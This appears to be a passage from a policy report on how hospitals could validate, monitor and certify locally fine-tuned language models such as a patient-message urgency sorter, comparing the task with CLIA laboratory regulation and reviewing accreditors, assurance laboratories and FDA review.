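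The best published figure for comparison is lower, at 115 person-hours for two models, or about 58 per model. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes this audit of two models at Stanford that identify patients who may be near the end of life. The audit needed far fewer labels, with minimum samples of 176 patients in primary care, 66 in general hospital wards and 19 in inpatient oncology. Labelling was also quick, because clinicians only had to say whether they would be surprised if their own patient died within a year or two. The audit didn't include a silent trial or continuing monitoring.

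The Stanford audit was still worth doing. On the general wards, Epic's model, at the threshold tested, identified only 20% of the patients doctors considered at risk, while Stanford's own model identified 69%. But the audit took 115 hours over eight to ten months, at a university hospital with a large informatics department. The clinicians surveyed most often named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as barriers to doing such audits routinely. A small hospital might face the same problems with fewer people to resolve them.

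Labelling is the part of the estimate most likely to grow. If the hospital wanted to show a miss rate under 1% and the sorter missed three urgent messages, the nurses would have to label about 9,400 messages, which would take 313 hours. Coding tools may save the engineer time, but the hospital can't safely hand the labelling to another language model. In Basu and colleagues' study, prompted models missed most of the hazards that physicians had identified.

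A clinic that receives 20 messages a day would need the same 3,600 labelled messages, which would take six months to arrive. If it followed the same yearly routine, its staff would spend about three minutes on testing for every message that arrived, when they could read the message in one minute. For a clinic that small, reading every message promptly is safer than testing a sorter and takes less staff time.

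Even a larger hospital needs someone with time to do the work. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* warns that counting monitoring as general IT overhead can hide whether existing staff can take it on without dropping other work. The 200-bed hospital's engineer would need about 160 hours a year for the sorter, and more for each additional model.

### How small laboratories avoid the work

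A small laboratory rarely needs to establish a test's performance from scratch. It can run a waived test by following the manufacturer's instructions, buy a cleared kit and verify it, or send the specimen to a larger laboratory. Each option has a rough equivalent for models, but none saves a hospital as much work as it saves a laboratory.

Using the base model unmodified looks most like running a waived test. The hospital avoids the damage fine-tuning can do to safety behaviour and no longer has to retrain every quarter, which cuts the yearly work from 371 hours to 128. It still has to do nearly all the accuracy testing before launch, because a general language model comes with no evidence that it can sort this hospital's messages accurately. A urine dipstick, by contrast, has a stated purpose, and its maker has tested it for that purpose.

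Buying a finished product is closer to buying a cleared kit, as long as the vendor has tested it properly for the same use. The hospital could then run a smaller check of the vendor's claims. Labeling 730 messages, about 60 of them urgent, would take two nurses about 24 hours in total, instead of 120. The test should show about 3 misses if the product misses 5% of urgent messages, as the vendor claims, and about 12 if it misses 20% at this hospital. A test this small can't measure the miss rate precisely, but it will usually expose a product that works badly there.

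A small hospital could also send its messages to a larger hospital that runs its own sorter, much as a laboratory sends specimens to another laboratory. The larger hospital would keep the model up to date, and the smaller one would need a privacy contract and a plan for when the connection fails. Unlike a creatinine test, however, a sorter can be less accurate for one hospital's patients than for another's, so the smaller hospital would still have to run the 730-message check.

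### Borrowing an adapter from a larger hospital

A small hospital might prefer to download an adapter that a larger one has already validated. The file is small and free to copy, although the larger hospital has to make sure it doesn't contain memorised patient records. An adapter that works in one hospital may not work in another, which is the harder problem.

The study by Rahman and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they can. The researchers fine-tuned their readmission model separately for each of the system's four hospitals, and also fine-tuned a shared version on notes from all four. The scores are for new patients from a later period, and guessing would score 50%.

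| Hospital | Notes for fine-tuning | Shared version | Local version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 51,545 | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 4,502 | 69.9% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 3,451 | 51.2% | 57.2% |

At Hospital 4, the shared version was barely better than guessing, even though its training data included the hospital's own notes. A hospital outside the system would have had even less in common with that data. Adding data from elsewhere didn't help either. A version trained on 107,286 notes chosen for their similarity to Hospital 4's scored 50.0%.

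A test on a random sample of notes from the same years as the training data would have missed the problem, because the shared version scored 70.9% on such a sample at Hospital 4. A small hospital therefore has to test a borrowed adapter on recent messages from new patients.

The local version still scored only 57.2% at Hospital 4, which is too low to be useful. For some tasks, a small hospital may have no good model, whether it borrows one or trains its own. However, Hospital 4 supplied only about 2% of the notes, so its scores may be imprecise.

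An adapter that sorts messages should transfer between hospitals better than one that predicts readmission, because readmission depends more on the hospital. A message about crushing chest pain means the same thing anywhere, but whether a message is urgent also depends on local arrangements, such as whether the clinic has a nurse on call at night. Patients in different places may also use different words or languages. Nobody appears to have tested a message-sorting adapter across unrelated hospitals. Until someone does, a small hospital should treat a borrowed adapter as it would a vendor's product and check it on at least 730 of its own recent messages.

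### Sharing the test as well as the model

Small hospitals could also divide up the labelling. Suppose ten of them agree on a definition of "urgent" and use the same adapter. Each would then label 360 of the 3,600 messages, which would take about 12 nurse-hours.

The group must look at each hospital's results separately, because the average could hide a case like Hospital 4. Each hospital would contribute about 30 urgent messages. If the adapter misses 3% of them at nine hospitals and 40% at the tenth, the group would see about 20 misses in 300, or 6.7%. That rate looks only slightly too high, but 12 of the misses would come from the tenth hospital, which should plainly not use the adapter. Thirty urgent messages are enough to detect a failure that large, but not to distinguish a 3% miss rate from an 8% one.

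Pooling validation work can't replace all local testing. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) argues that hospitals can share software and guidelines for evaluating models, but that each has to test a tool within its own workflow. A shared test could show whether an adapter recognises urgent messages, but not whether the nurses at one hospital open them in time.

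Rural hospitals may find even this difficult. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published research, found that problems with the amount and quality of rural data weakened the evaluation of predictive models. Pooling provides more data, but it can't correct poor records.

### Would strict rules shut small hospitals out?

If the law required thorough testing of every local model, small hospitals might give up on local models, while large centres could spread the cost over many patients. Light requirements could let small hospitals use models that nobody had checked. Both concerns are reasonable, but there is better evidence for the second. Nobody has yet observed the effects of strict rules, whereas American rules on testing are already light, and 59% of the independent hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 did not report testing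 most of their models for accuracy.

The estimate also suggests that testing alone wouldn't stop a 200-bed hospital from fine-tuning its own model. The hospital could probably find 320 hours to test a tool that decides which patients wait. Requiring a full FDA submission as well could stop it, and laboratories made a similar argument about tests for rare diseases.

A strict rule that applied only to models hospitals make themselves could backfire by pushing some hospitals to buy models instead. Hospitals that rely on their health-record vendor's models are less likely to test them locally, and a bought model can perform worse than its maker reported, as the Epic sepsis tool did. Any duty to test on local patients should therefore cover bought and borrowed models too, though with a smaller test when someone else has already done a larger one.

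The limit on missed emergencies shouldn't be looser for a small hospital, because a missed heart attack is just as dangerous there. The hospital could meet the limit by testing on its own, pooling its messages with other hospitals, or checking a borrowed adapter. If it can't manage any of these, its nurses can keep reading messages in the order they arrive.

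## How far does the comparison with laboratory tests hold?

CLIA's methods suit a local model that returns one of a few answers, such as the 200-bed hospital's message sorter. They are harder to apply to a model that writes discharge summaries, and they work poorly for an assistant that staff can ask anything. CLIA doesn't cover these models outside a laboratory, so people who favour the comparison want lawmakers to extend the law or copy it.

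### Two proposals from December 2024

Local oversight was proposed before the comparison with CLIA. *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* argued that local health systems should regulate most clinical AI, partly because national agencies would need far more money to keep up. In December 2024, two groups of researchers proposed, about a week apart, basing oversight on CLIA.

The first group included Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah. It compared the quality rules for laboratories with what clinical AI needs, concluded that most of CLIA's principles would apply, and proposed changes to make the framework suitable for AI. The group wanted this framework to complement more centralised regulation. Hospitals and their professional staff would be responsible for a model's quality for as long as they used it.

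Herman, Reece and Weissman (2024), in *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*, propose a framework that gives both federal agencies and hospitals a role, as laboratory regulation does. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health policy institute where Herman and Weissman are fellows, they value three things in CLIA: a named person answers for the results, riskier and more complex tests get closer checks, and staff keep verifying that a test still works. They would also give duties to the companies that host AI products, because a clinician can't be expected to spot every way an opaque tool might fail. Weissman complains that current regulation ignores "how hospitals will oversee homegrown systems", a category that includes the message sorter.

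The two proposals differ mostly in emphasis. Jackson's group focuses on adapting CLIA for hospitals, while Herman and colleagues give more attention to the federal role and to vendors. Herman and colleagues also warn that the balance between safety and innovation in laboratory regulation is fragile. The Texas court struck down FDA's rule less than four months later.

Jackson also seems to want stricter oversight than laboratories have. In the 2024 lecture slides *So You Think You Know What "Diagnosis" Means?*, Jackson predicts that AI will need "even more layers of quality management than clinical laboratories have". Herman describes laboratory oversight as already "so much higher than in most of medicine".

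The slides include an example of why each site needs its own checks. Laboratories stain breast tumours to find out whether hormone-based treatment is likely to work. The tests did well in trials that the FDA oversaw. When many laboratories began running them, some tests gave false negatives because laboratories preserved the tissue differently or used different cutoffs for a positive result. As a result, many women in the early 2000s missed a treatment that would have helped them. Jackson thinks the Epic sepsis tool failed for similar reasons, including the lack of local validation and of proficiency testing across hospitals.

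### A laboratory association asks for a central role

In July 2026 the Association for Diagnostics and Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), a professional society, recommended in *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* that laboratories become "foundational governance and operational partners" for AI throughout health care. ADLM argues that hospitals now leave AI to IT departments, research groups or vendors, so it is often unclear who is responsible for it, whereas laboratories already know how to validate, monitor and document complex systems.

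Under the report's 11 recommendations, hospitals would have every model independently tested on their own patients before use, whether they bought it or built it, and would monitor it afterwards. Professional societies, regulators and accreditors would create outside testing programmes for AI, and payment systems would cover the cost of oversight.

This would bring work, money and influence to ADLM's members. The 2024 proposers have related interests, since Herman directs a hospital laboratory and Jackson's slides list him as medical director for business development at ARUP Laboratories. Their experience also helps them know which CLIA rules are useful. But even if laboratory methods work for AI, laboratory staff may not be the right people to apply them. A pathologist can design a good validation study without knowing how nurses judge a message about dizziness. ADLM accepts that no single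 discipline has all the necessary expertise.

### CLIA's duties, translated

The table shows what each of CLIA's main duties could mean for a hospital that fine-tunes its own model.

| CLIA duty | Version for a local model | Does a working version exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Director | One named, qualified person approves each model and can switch it off | Partly. Some hospitals have someone in charge of AI, but CLIA's qualifications and penalties don't apply |
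| Complexity category | A category based on how much harm a wrong output could do | Not for American hospitals' own models |
| Verification | Check a finished product's figures on local patients | Yes, if the vendor has figures for the same use |
| Establishing performance | Test the fine-tuned model on local cases before using it | The methods exist, but no American rule clearly requires them outside laboratories |
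| Quality control | Watch the model's outputs and recheck a sample | Partly. Some hospitals monitor their models, with no common standard |
| Proficiency testing | An outside body sends cases the model has never seen | No established programme for models such as the sorter |
| Inspection | An outsider regularly examines the records and outputs | Only for AI used in a laboratory |

Most of these duties already apply to AI that a laboratory uses on specimens. The College of American Pathologists (CAP 2026) told the health department that the laboratories it accredits must check the accuracy of their tests at least twice a year, through proficiency testing or another method, and that AI needs checking at least as often. Discoveries in Health Policy, relying on a ChatGPT summary, reports that the college's inspectors can also examine how often slide scans fail and how a laboratory resolves conflicting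 readings. Inspectors may therefore check a hospital's slide-reading model but not its message sorter.

In November 2022, federal advisers recommended broadening the definition of what CLIA covers. CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee (CLIAC) Recommendations Table* (2023) records their proposal that "materials derived from the human body" should include data from a specimen, such as images and genetic sequences. The government dissolved the committee in 2025, according to Epstein Becker Green. Even the broader definition would probably exclude a message that a patient typed at home.

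The duty to appoint a director is the easiest to copy. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, describes an emerging job, chief health AI officer, whose holder vets new models, monitors them and may retire those that perform badly. A 200-bed hospital may not be able to afford one, but CLIA lets one person direct up to five laboratories, and small hospitals could share an AI director in the same way. ADLM would also accept a committee instead of a director, but that would lose much of the benefit of naming one person.

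The college's letter is also weak on accountability. The college asks the government to repeal the rule on discrimination by decision support tools, arguing that vendors should answer for bias in the tools because physicians don't create them. A hospital that fine-tuned its own model can't use that argument, since it chose the training data.

CLIA's complexity categories would need more change. FDA scores a test largely on how hard it is to run and interpret. The sorter runs by itself and returns one word, so it would score low, even though it can leave a patient with chest pain waiting. ADLM's approach of basing oversight on risk is better, because triage would get some of the strictest oversight and scheduling some of the lightest. CLIA's default for homemade tests is still worth copying, because it would put a fine-tuned model in the strictest category unless a regulator decided otherwise.

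### Daily controls and five-sample tests

Laboratories run control samples every day because a reagent can spoil overnight. The sorter's parameters don't degrade that way, so if the engineer sent it the same two control messages each morning, it would almost always return the same labels, no matter how much the patients' messages had changed. Daily controls would therefore detect a broken server but not a model that no longer suited its patients.

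CLIA's rules for Pap smears are a better precedent. Before reporting results, a laboratory must have a second person review at least 10% of the cases that its screeners have called negative, including some from women at higher risk. If the sorter marks 160 of 200 daily messages as routine, the same rule would require rechecking 16 a day. At one minute each, this would take about 97 hours a year, compared with the previous section's estimate of 40. Rechecking before anyone relied on the labels would also find some missed emergencies in time to help the patient.

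Proficiency testing would have to be larger than it usually is for laboratories. Suppose a sorter misses 20% of urgent messages. On a laboratory's usual round of five samples, its chance of getting at least the required four right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.33 + 0.41 = 0.74

So this dangerous sorter would pass about three rounds in four. Five samples are more informative for a cholesterol test, because each result shows how far the laboratory is from the true value, while a label is only right or wrong. With 60 urgent messages and a pass mark of 54, the same sorter would pass only 3% of the time, and one that missed 5% of urgent messages would pass 97% of the time. The round would also need routine messages, because otherwise a sorter that marked everything urgent would get a perfect score.

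### One answer or many

A creatinine test returns one number, which the laboratory can compare with the correct value. A tester can't check a discharge summary this way, because two doctors can write good summaries of the same hospital stay that have hardly a sentence in common. The tester has to break each summary into separate facts and check them against the record.

Small error rates add up when a model writes at length. If each summary contains 30 facts and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 26% of summaries (1 − 0.99³⁰) will contain at least one error. Some errors hardly matter, while others could lead the next doctor to give the wrong drug. The hospital therefore has to count the errors and grade how serious each one is.

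An assistant that answers any question is even harder to test. A laboratory machine that runs 50 tests needs 50 studies, but the assistant has no fixed list of uses. Suppose the hospital divided its staff's questions into 200 types and had clinicians grade 60 answers of each type. At five minutes an answer, the grading would take 1,000 hours, about three times as long as all the sorter's testing before launch, and staff would still ask questions outside the 200 types.

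The laboratory profession partly concedes this. CAP says it is hard to define one standard way of checking AI, because AI ranges from simple linear regression to complex neural networks. CAP still thinks CLIA can inform quality goals in other specialties, although CLIA's rules don't directly apply to them.

### No standard sample for a good summary

The CDC runs standardisation programmes for cholesterol and for haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar. ADLM's *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight* cites them as evidence that shared reference systems make results from different laboratories more comparable. A laboratory can check its cholesterol results against reference values and find, for example, that they are 5% too high, without relying on anyone's judgement.

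For the message sorter, the nearest equivalent to a physical standard is the set of labels that a panel of clinicians gives its test messages. Those labels are less certain than a reference value, but Pap smear and tumour stain results also depend on a person's judgement, and CLIA covers those tests. The lack of a physical standard is therefore no reason to reject the comparison for models that sort or classify.

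A summary has no such standard, but a hospital could adapt the laboratory's recovery test for drain fluid. It could write a fictional patient record containing 20 facts that any discharge summary should mention. If 18 appeared in the model's draft, the model's recovery would be 90%. The hospital could also use "blank" records, in which the patient had no procedures, and count how often the model invented one.

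These tests measure what a summary leaves out or makes up. They can't show whether it is clear or emphasises what the next doctor needs to know. Invented records are also likely to be tidier than real ones. Doctors would still have to review a sample of real drafts.

### Changes with side effects

When a laboratory changes its creatinine reagent, the creatinine results may shift, but the change will seldom affect the sodium test on the same machine, so the laboratory can concentrate on the test it changed. Fine-tuning a model for one task can also alter unrelated behaviour, such as which requests it refuses. A hospital that retested only the intended task could therefore follow CLIA's approach carefully and still miss harmful changes.

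A bad reagent also tends to shift results in a consistent direction, for example by making them 10% too high, and a control sample will reveal the error. A language model may handle 50 messages about chest pain correctly and miss the next because the patient called the pain heartburn. Jackson points out in the slides that predictable errors are safer than unpredictable ones.

CLIA's list of performance characteristics ends with a catch-all for any others a test needs, and a similar rule for AI could name safety tests. These would be one of the extra layers Jackson expects AI to need. The sorter avoids most of the problem because software limits its output. A drafting model has no such limit, so the hospital would have to repeat the safety tests each time it retrained the model.

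### Test cases that leak into training

A laboratory uses up a proficiency sample by testing it, but anyone can copy a written case. The engineer might add last year's test cases to the training data because they come with reliable labels. Someone might also post them online, where the developer of the next base model could collect them. In either case, the model could then score well by remembering the answers.

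Suppose a sorter misses 20% of urgent messages it hasn't seen before but correctly labels every one it remembers. If half the urgent messages in a test leaked into its training data, it will appear to miss only 10%.

CLIA forbids laboratories from comparing answers before the deadline, and a version for AI would also have to forbid training on the cases at any time. The testing body would need new cases for every round, since it couldn't easily prove that an old one hadn't leaked. Real messages would make the best cases, but they contain private information, and hospitals may disagree about which are urgent. ADLM recommends outside testing programmes for AI without explaining how they would prevent leaks.

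### Accurate labels that may not help patients

ADLM says laboratories must evaluate both the analytical and the clinical performance of a test before using it, but CLIA's rules require less and leave a gap on clinical validity. AI rules copied faithfully from CLIA would have the same gap.

Jackson illustrates the danger with thyroid screening in South Korea, although the test there was an ultrasound scan rather than a laboratory test. Small, cheap scanners could detect nodules less than a centimetre across. Screening became popular in the early 2000s, and doctors diagnosed thousands of cancers that would not have harmed the patient. People had their thyroids removed or destroyed unnecessarily and then needed hormone tablets for life.

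Similarly, the sorter's labels could agree with the clinicians' while patients waited as long as before, perhaps because the nurses were too busy to open urgent messages sooner. Jackson proposes comparing a test's results with what later happens to patients and adjusting the test with long-term data, which he admits is slow. This would be much faster for some models than for most laboratory tests. A missed emergency often becomes obvious within days, and a prediction of readmission within 30 days can be checked after 30 days. Hospitals could therefore meet a stricter rule on clinical validity for these models than CLIA sets for laboratories.

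### Who would pay, and who would object

Herman and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled how to fund their proposal, according to Penn LDI. They expect record-system vendors and others to object that the plan would be too burdensome and could stifle innovation. Herman mainly replies that CLIA has regulated medical tests locally for decades.

That record doesn't show how hospitals would pay for testing. Laboratories pay for CLIA through fees and can recover the cost from what they charge for tests. A hospital usually can't charge anyone for sorting a message. At the higher of the two rates used earlier, testing the sorter after launch would cost about $37,000 a year, or roughly 50 cents for each of its 73,000 messages. ADLM wants payment systems to cover such work. CAP wants Medicare to pay for AI outside the physician fee schedule, because higher spending within that schedule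 requires cuts to other physician payments.

Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes a cheaper approach for AI medical devices. It would apply only where unpredictable outputs coincide with a real risk of harm, and would include periodic retesting with existing test data. Reusing that data would spare hospitals much of the labelling but make leaks more likely. Laboratories also want limits on regulation. In its comments on CLIA reform, summarised in *CLIA’s future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026), the College of American Pathologists (CAP) asks regulators to avoid unnecessary burdens.

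Sharing a model also raises the question of who is responsible for what. *Tying Together* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026) explains that CLIA already recognises "distributive testing", in which several laboratories work on one specimen. A CDC working group suggested that if one laboratory processes a specimen and another interprets the result, each should have its own certificate. On the same principle, a large hospital that sorted a small hospital's messages would be responsible for the labels, and the small hospital for what its nurses did with them.

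### Which local models fit

The comparison holds best for models that read slides or interpret laboratory results, because the laboratory already has the staff, records and inspections. It also holds for the message sorter and for models that predict events such as readmission, as long as software limits the output and clinicians or later events can show the right answer. The sorter is harder to check than a creatinine test because it has side effects and relies on human judgement, but the hospital can manage both.

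ADLM's July report recommends laboratory methods for clinical AI in general, while its 2026 position statement covers only tools that predict or classify using laboratory data, and excludes generative AI. The evidence supports a scope between the two, since the sorter uses no laboratory data but poses much the same testing problem as a tool that does.

Laboratory methods can measure how often a model omits or invents facts in discharge summaries, but even if the model passes these tests, a doctor still has to read every draft before signing it. By contrast, a laboratory that has validated a creatinine test can report most results without a doctor checking each one.

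Clinician-style licensing, which FDA's discussion paper also raised, is a better model for an open-ended assistant. No one can test an assistant on every question a patient might ask, and medical boards can't do that with doctors either. In the version Penn LDI describes, an assistant that passed its exams and a supervised period would get a licence for a defined range of tasks, renewable every year or two. But fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour, so the hospital would have to put the assistant back under supervision each time it changed the adapter.

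## Who should certify a locally modified model?

An outside accreditor that regularly visits the hospital is probably the best body to certify a model like the message sorter. American hospitals can already earn certificates for how they manage AI, but these don't show that any particular model works.

### Base model, modification and use

A certificate could cover the base model, a hospital's modification of it, or one hospital's use of the modified model. Different people hold the evidence for each.

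The developer knows the most about the base model, including its training data and safety test results. Outsiders can also test an open-weight model, and one good evaluation could serve every hospital that uses the model.

The hospital's engineer has the adapter, the training settings and the test scores from before and after fine-tuning. The engineer also has the patients' messages, which an outsider would need to see to check the labels.

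The evidence about how the sorter is used is spread among the nurses and their managers, who know whether anyone reads the routine messages before going home and whether a colleague has started using it for the children's clinic. Much of this is never written down, so a certifier would have to visit.

A fine-tuned model can be unsafe even if its base model was approved, because fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken refusals. A hospital can also use an approved modification unsafely. Even an accurate model for sorting patient messages by urgency misses some emergencies, and those patients depend on how soon a nurse reads the messages it didn't mark as urgent.

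| Possible certifier | Independence | Competence | Access to weights and patient data | Cost to a small hospital | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own committee | Low | Varies widely | Full | Staff time | Immediate |
| Base-model developer | Low | High for the base model only | Base model only | None, if it publishes its tests | Very little after release |
| FDA | High | High for products, low for daily use | What the hospital submits | High | Strong, if the model is a device |
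| CMS, through accreditors | Fairly high, though hospitals pay the accreditors | High for hospital routines, mostly untested for models | Full, during a visit | Moderate | Strong, if Medicare payment depends on it |
| Independent laboratory | Depends on its funders | High for testing | What the hospital sends | A fee for each model | None |
| State | High | Low in most states | What state law lets it demand | Varies | Strong, through the hospital's licence |

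No candidate does well on every criterion. The hospital's committee can switch the sorter off within minutes, but it would be judging its colleagues' work. Such a committee can still reject a poor model, as the University of Wisconsin's did.

New York's review of laboratory tests shows that a state can hire experts and demand evidence, but states have mostly used their AI laws for other purposes. The law firm Baker Donelson's guide, *AI Governance in Health Care*, lists laws on telling patients about AI, insurers' decisions and mental health chatbots. Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May 2026 with a narrower one that exempts organisations covered by HIPAA from most duties. The federal government has also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which may discourage states from doing more.

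### What the Joint Commission certifies

The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of American hospitals. In September 2025 it published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups. Its seven parts cover governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety problems, risk and bias, and staff training. The guidance recommends that hospitals name someone to lead their use of AI, keep their governing board informed, and check tools more often when those tools influence clinical decisions.

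The guidance covers tools that hospitals develop themselves, so it applies to the message sorter. But much of its testing advice consists of questions for a vendor, which the 200-bed hospital doesn't have. The guidance sets no minimum number of test cases and no limit on missed emergencies. It is explicitly not intended to direct how anyone develops AI tools or to validate those tools. In CHAI's announcement, the Joint Commission's president said the guidance would help organisations "self-govern with AI".

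Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) doubt that small hospitals can follow the guidance they discuss in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and these hospitals may lack the skills and money for a bias audit. They also ask why thousands of organisations should each do the same work. Hospitals don't examine every doctor's competence from scratch, because state licensing agencies have already done much of that. This is a good argument for testing base models and commercial products centrally, but a much weaker one for centrally testing an adapter that only one hospital uses, since nobody else would be repeating the work.

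In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification to go with the guidance. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists its five areas as governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. It doesn't certify individual AI products and, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, it doesn't certify appropriate uses either. The certificate therefore covers the institution, not its base models, its modifications or any particular use. A hospital whose procedures looked sound could in principle earn it while running a sorter that misses a fifth of emergencies.

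The Joint Commission intends its certification to suit small rural clinics as well as large systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). The first organisation to earn it was Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey health network, which announced in July that it had passed a review of its AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026). The network had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*), so its success doesn't show that a hospital with one engineer could do the same.

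Other bodies have started similar programmes. URAC, another health care accreditor, accredited its first three organisations for AI in August (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). In December, the American College of Radiology announced a programme to examine how radiology departments govern, introduce and monitor AI, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). A specialist inspector may be able to ask harder questions about a model than a general hospital inspector, but nobody has yet shown that either kind of accreditation finds bad models.

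The Joint Commission could have power over locally modified models because Medicare accepts its accreditation of hospitals, just as CMS accepts private inspections of laboratories. Palmieri and colleagues noted that hospitals need accreditation to bill public and private insurers, but that the Joint Commission had not made following its AI guidance a condition of accreditation. A hospital can therefore ignore the guidance without losing Medicare money.

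### The plan for independent laboratories

CHAI's leaders first had a more ambitious plan. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), published in JAMA, proposed that government and industry jointly support laboratories that would test health AI models over time and at different sites, and share reports on the models' performance.

The authors also considered local, government-run and commercial laboratories, and helping developers to test their products locally. Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports that they suggested starting with a few laboratories that tried different approaches. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* says that a central network could overlook how each hospital works, but that small hospitals couldn't afford their own laboratories, and laboratories run by large AI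 developers would raise ethical problems.

CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, wanted about 30 laboratories across the country. But when about 80 people from member organisations met in October 2024, they were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay, and how poorer hospitals would benefit. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that Anderson was promising at the time to have two laboratories running by the end of that year.

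Politicians and investors mainly objected to who would control the network. In May 2024 Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. Republican lawmakers wrote to FDA that June, warning the agency not to hand its responsibilities to a group that didn't guarantee small businesses a role in governing it. The investment firm a16z, which backs health start-ups, argued that companies like Google and Microsoft would gain control over which products reached the market. Two federal officials left CHAI's board in July.

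In the Washington Examiner opinion article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* (October 2025), the Trump administration's deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, said the health department would not let the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) or any other private group act as an "implicitly government-backed regulator", or make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reports that O'Neill feared start-ups would have to join CHAI to compete. KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025) reports that CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that its 3,000 members included start-ups and small providers.

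The objection is fair, because a company shouldn't help decide whether its competitors' products pass. It could apply to hospital-built models too, since the 200-bed hospital's sorter might replace a product sold by a company that helped fund the laboratory. But public funding or strict conflict-of-interest rules could address this, so the objection isn't a good reason to reject independent testing altogether.

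Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the plan collapsed around the start of 2025, months before the opinion article, so federal opposition didn't end it either. Hospitals wanted more help with monitoring models already in use than with testing them before purchase. One of the best-funded hospitals in the country told Anderson it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

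A smaller version did open. In May 2025 CHAI certified a partnership between BeeKeeperAI, a software company, and two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that developers could test heart failure models on the schools' patient data but didn't have to publish the results. The partnership had no models to test when it opened. Mount Sinai was also an investor in BeeKeeperAI, though CHAI required its testing partners to disclose conflicts of interest.

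The partnership couldn't test a model on an individual hospital's data, so it wouldn't have helped much with the message sorter. By February 2026 CHAI was rebranding the programme, and it told its partner companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified. The American Heart Association is developing a narrower laboratory with the company Dandelion Health to test models that predict heart and related diseases. Laboratories like these could test base models and adapters that many hospitals share, but someone would still have to check how they work with each hospital's patients and routines.

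### Central review for some models only

In *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* (2022), Trishan Panch and colleagues proposed that the FDA review only the riskiest models and that hospitals oversee the rest. They expected too many models, changing too often, for a central agency to keep up. They also argued that an agency reviewing a model by itself can't account for the local conditions that determine whether it helps patients.

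They extended the 2014 to 2020 trend in FDA submissions in a straight line, which gave 185 for 2025, and warned that this was probably too low. FDA cleared 295 AI devices that year, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), about 60% more than the projection. FDA processed them, so volume alone hasn't made central review impossible. But few, if any, of those devices were models that hospitals had built for themselves. In the 2024 survey of 2,080 hospitals, about 740 had built at least some of their own predictive models. If each submitted one model a year, they would add two and a half times as many cases as FDA cleared in 2025.

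It isn't clear whether the message sorter would need central review. Panch and colleagues would send a model to the central regulator if it works without clinician review, could seriously harm patients, or is meant for national use. Their wording leaves open whether a model must meet both of the first two conditions or only one. A nurse eventually reads every message, but the sorter could cause serious harm by missing a heart attack. If either condition is enough, many useful hospital models would need central review.

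They also conceded that hospitals weren't ready. Their plan needs a new medical specialty in clinical AI, clear rules on who is accountable, shared data for testing, a register of which patients each model affected, and public involvement. A separate body would also oversee each hospital's AI department, much as ethics boards oversee research. The 200-bed hospital, which has one engineer, could keep a register by recording which version of the adapter labelled each message, but it would have to share the specialists and the oversight body with other hospitals.

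Four years later, in the *Lancet Digital Health* viewpoint *Bridging the gap*, Corso, Kim and colleagues described hospitals using decision-support software that no regulator had reviewed. They wrote that health systems knew some of their software fell under FDA's authority but used it anyway because the rules were ambiguous and FDA rarely enforced them. They proposed public disclosure of such software, structured talks between FDA and industry, and clearer guidance.

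Disclosure would take the 200-bed hospital very little work and would give regulators a list of local models, which they now lack. But a hospital that disclosed its sorter might reveal that it had made an unapproved device. Hospitals would be more willing to disclose if FDA promised not to penalise them just for being on the list.

FDA review also has a weakness, because it authorises most AI devices with little evidence that they improve patients' health. Clinical Research News' *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports an analysis that found only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been tested for this. The FDA could likewise approve the sorter without evidence that it improves patients' health.

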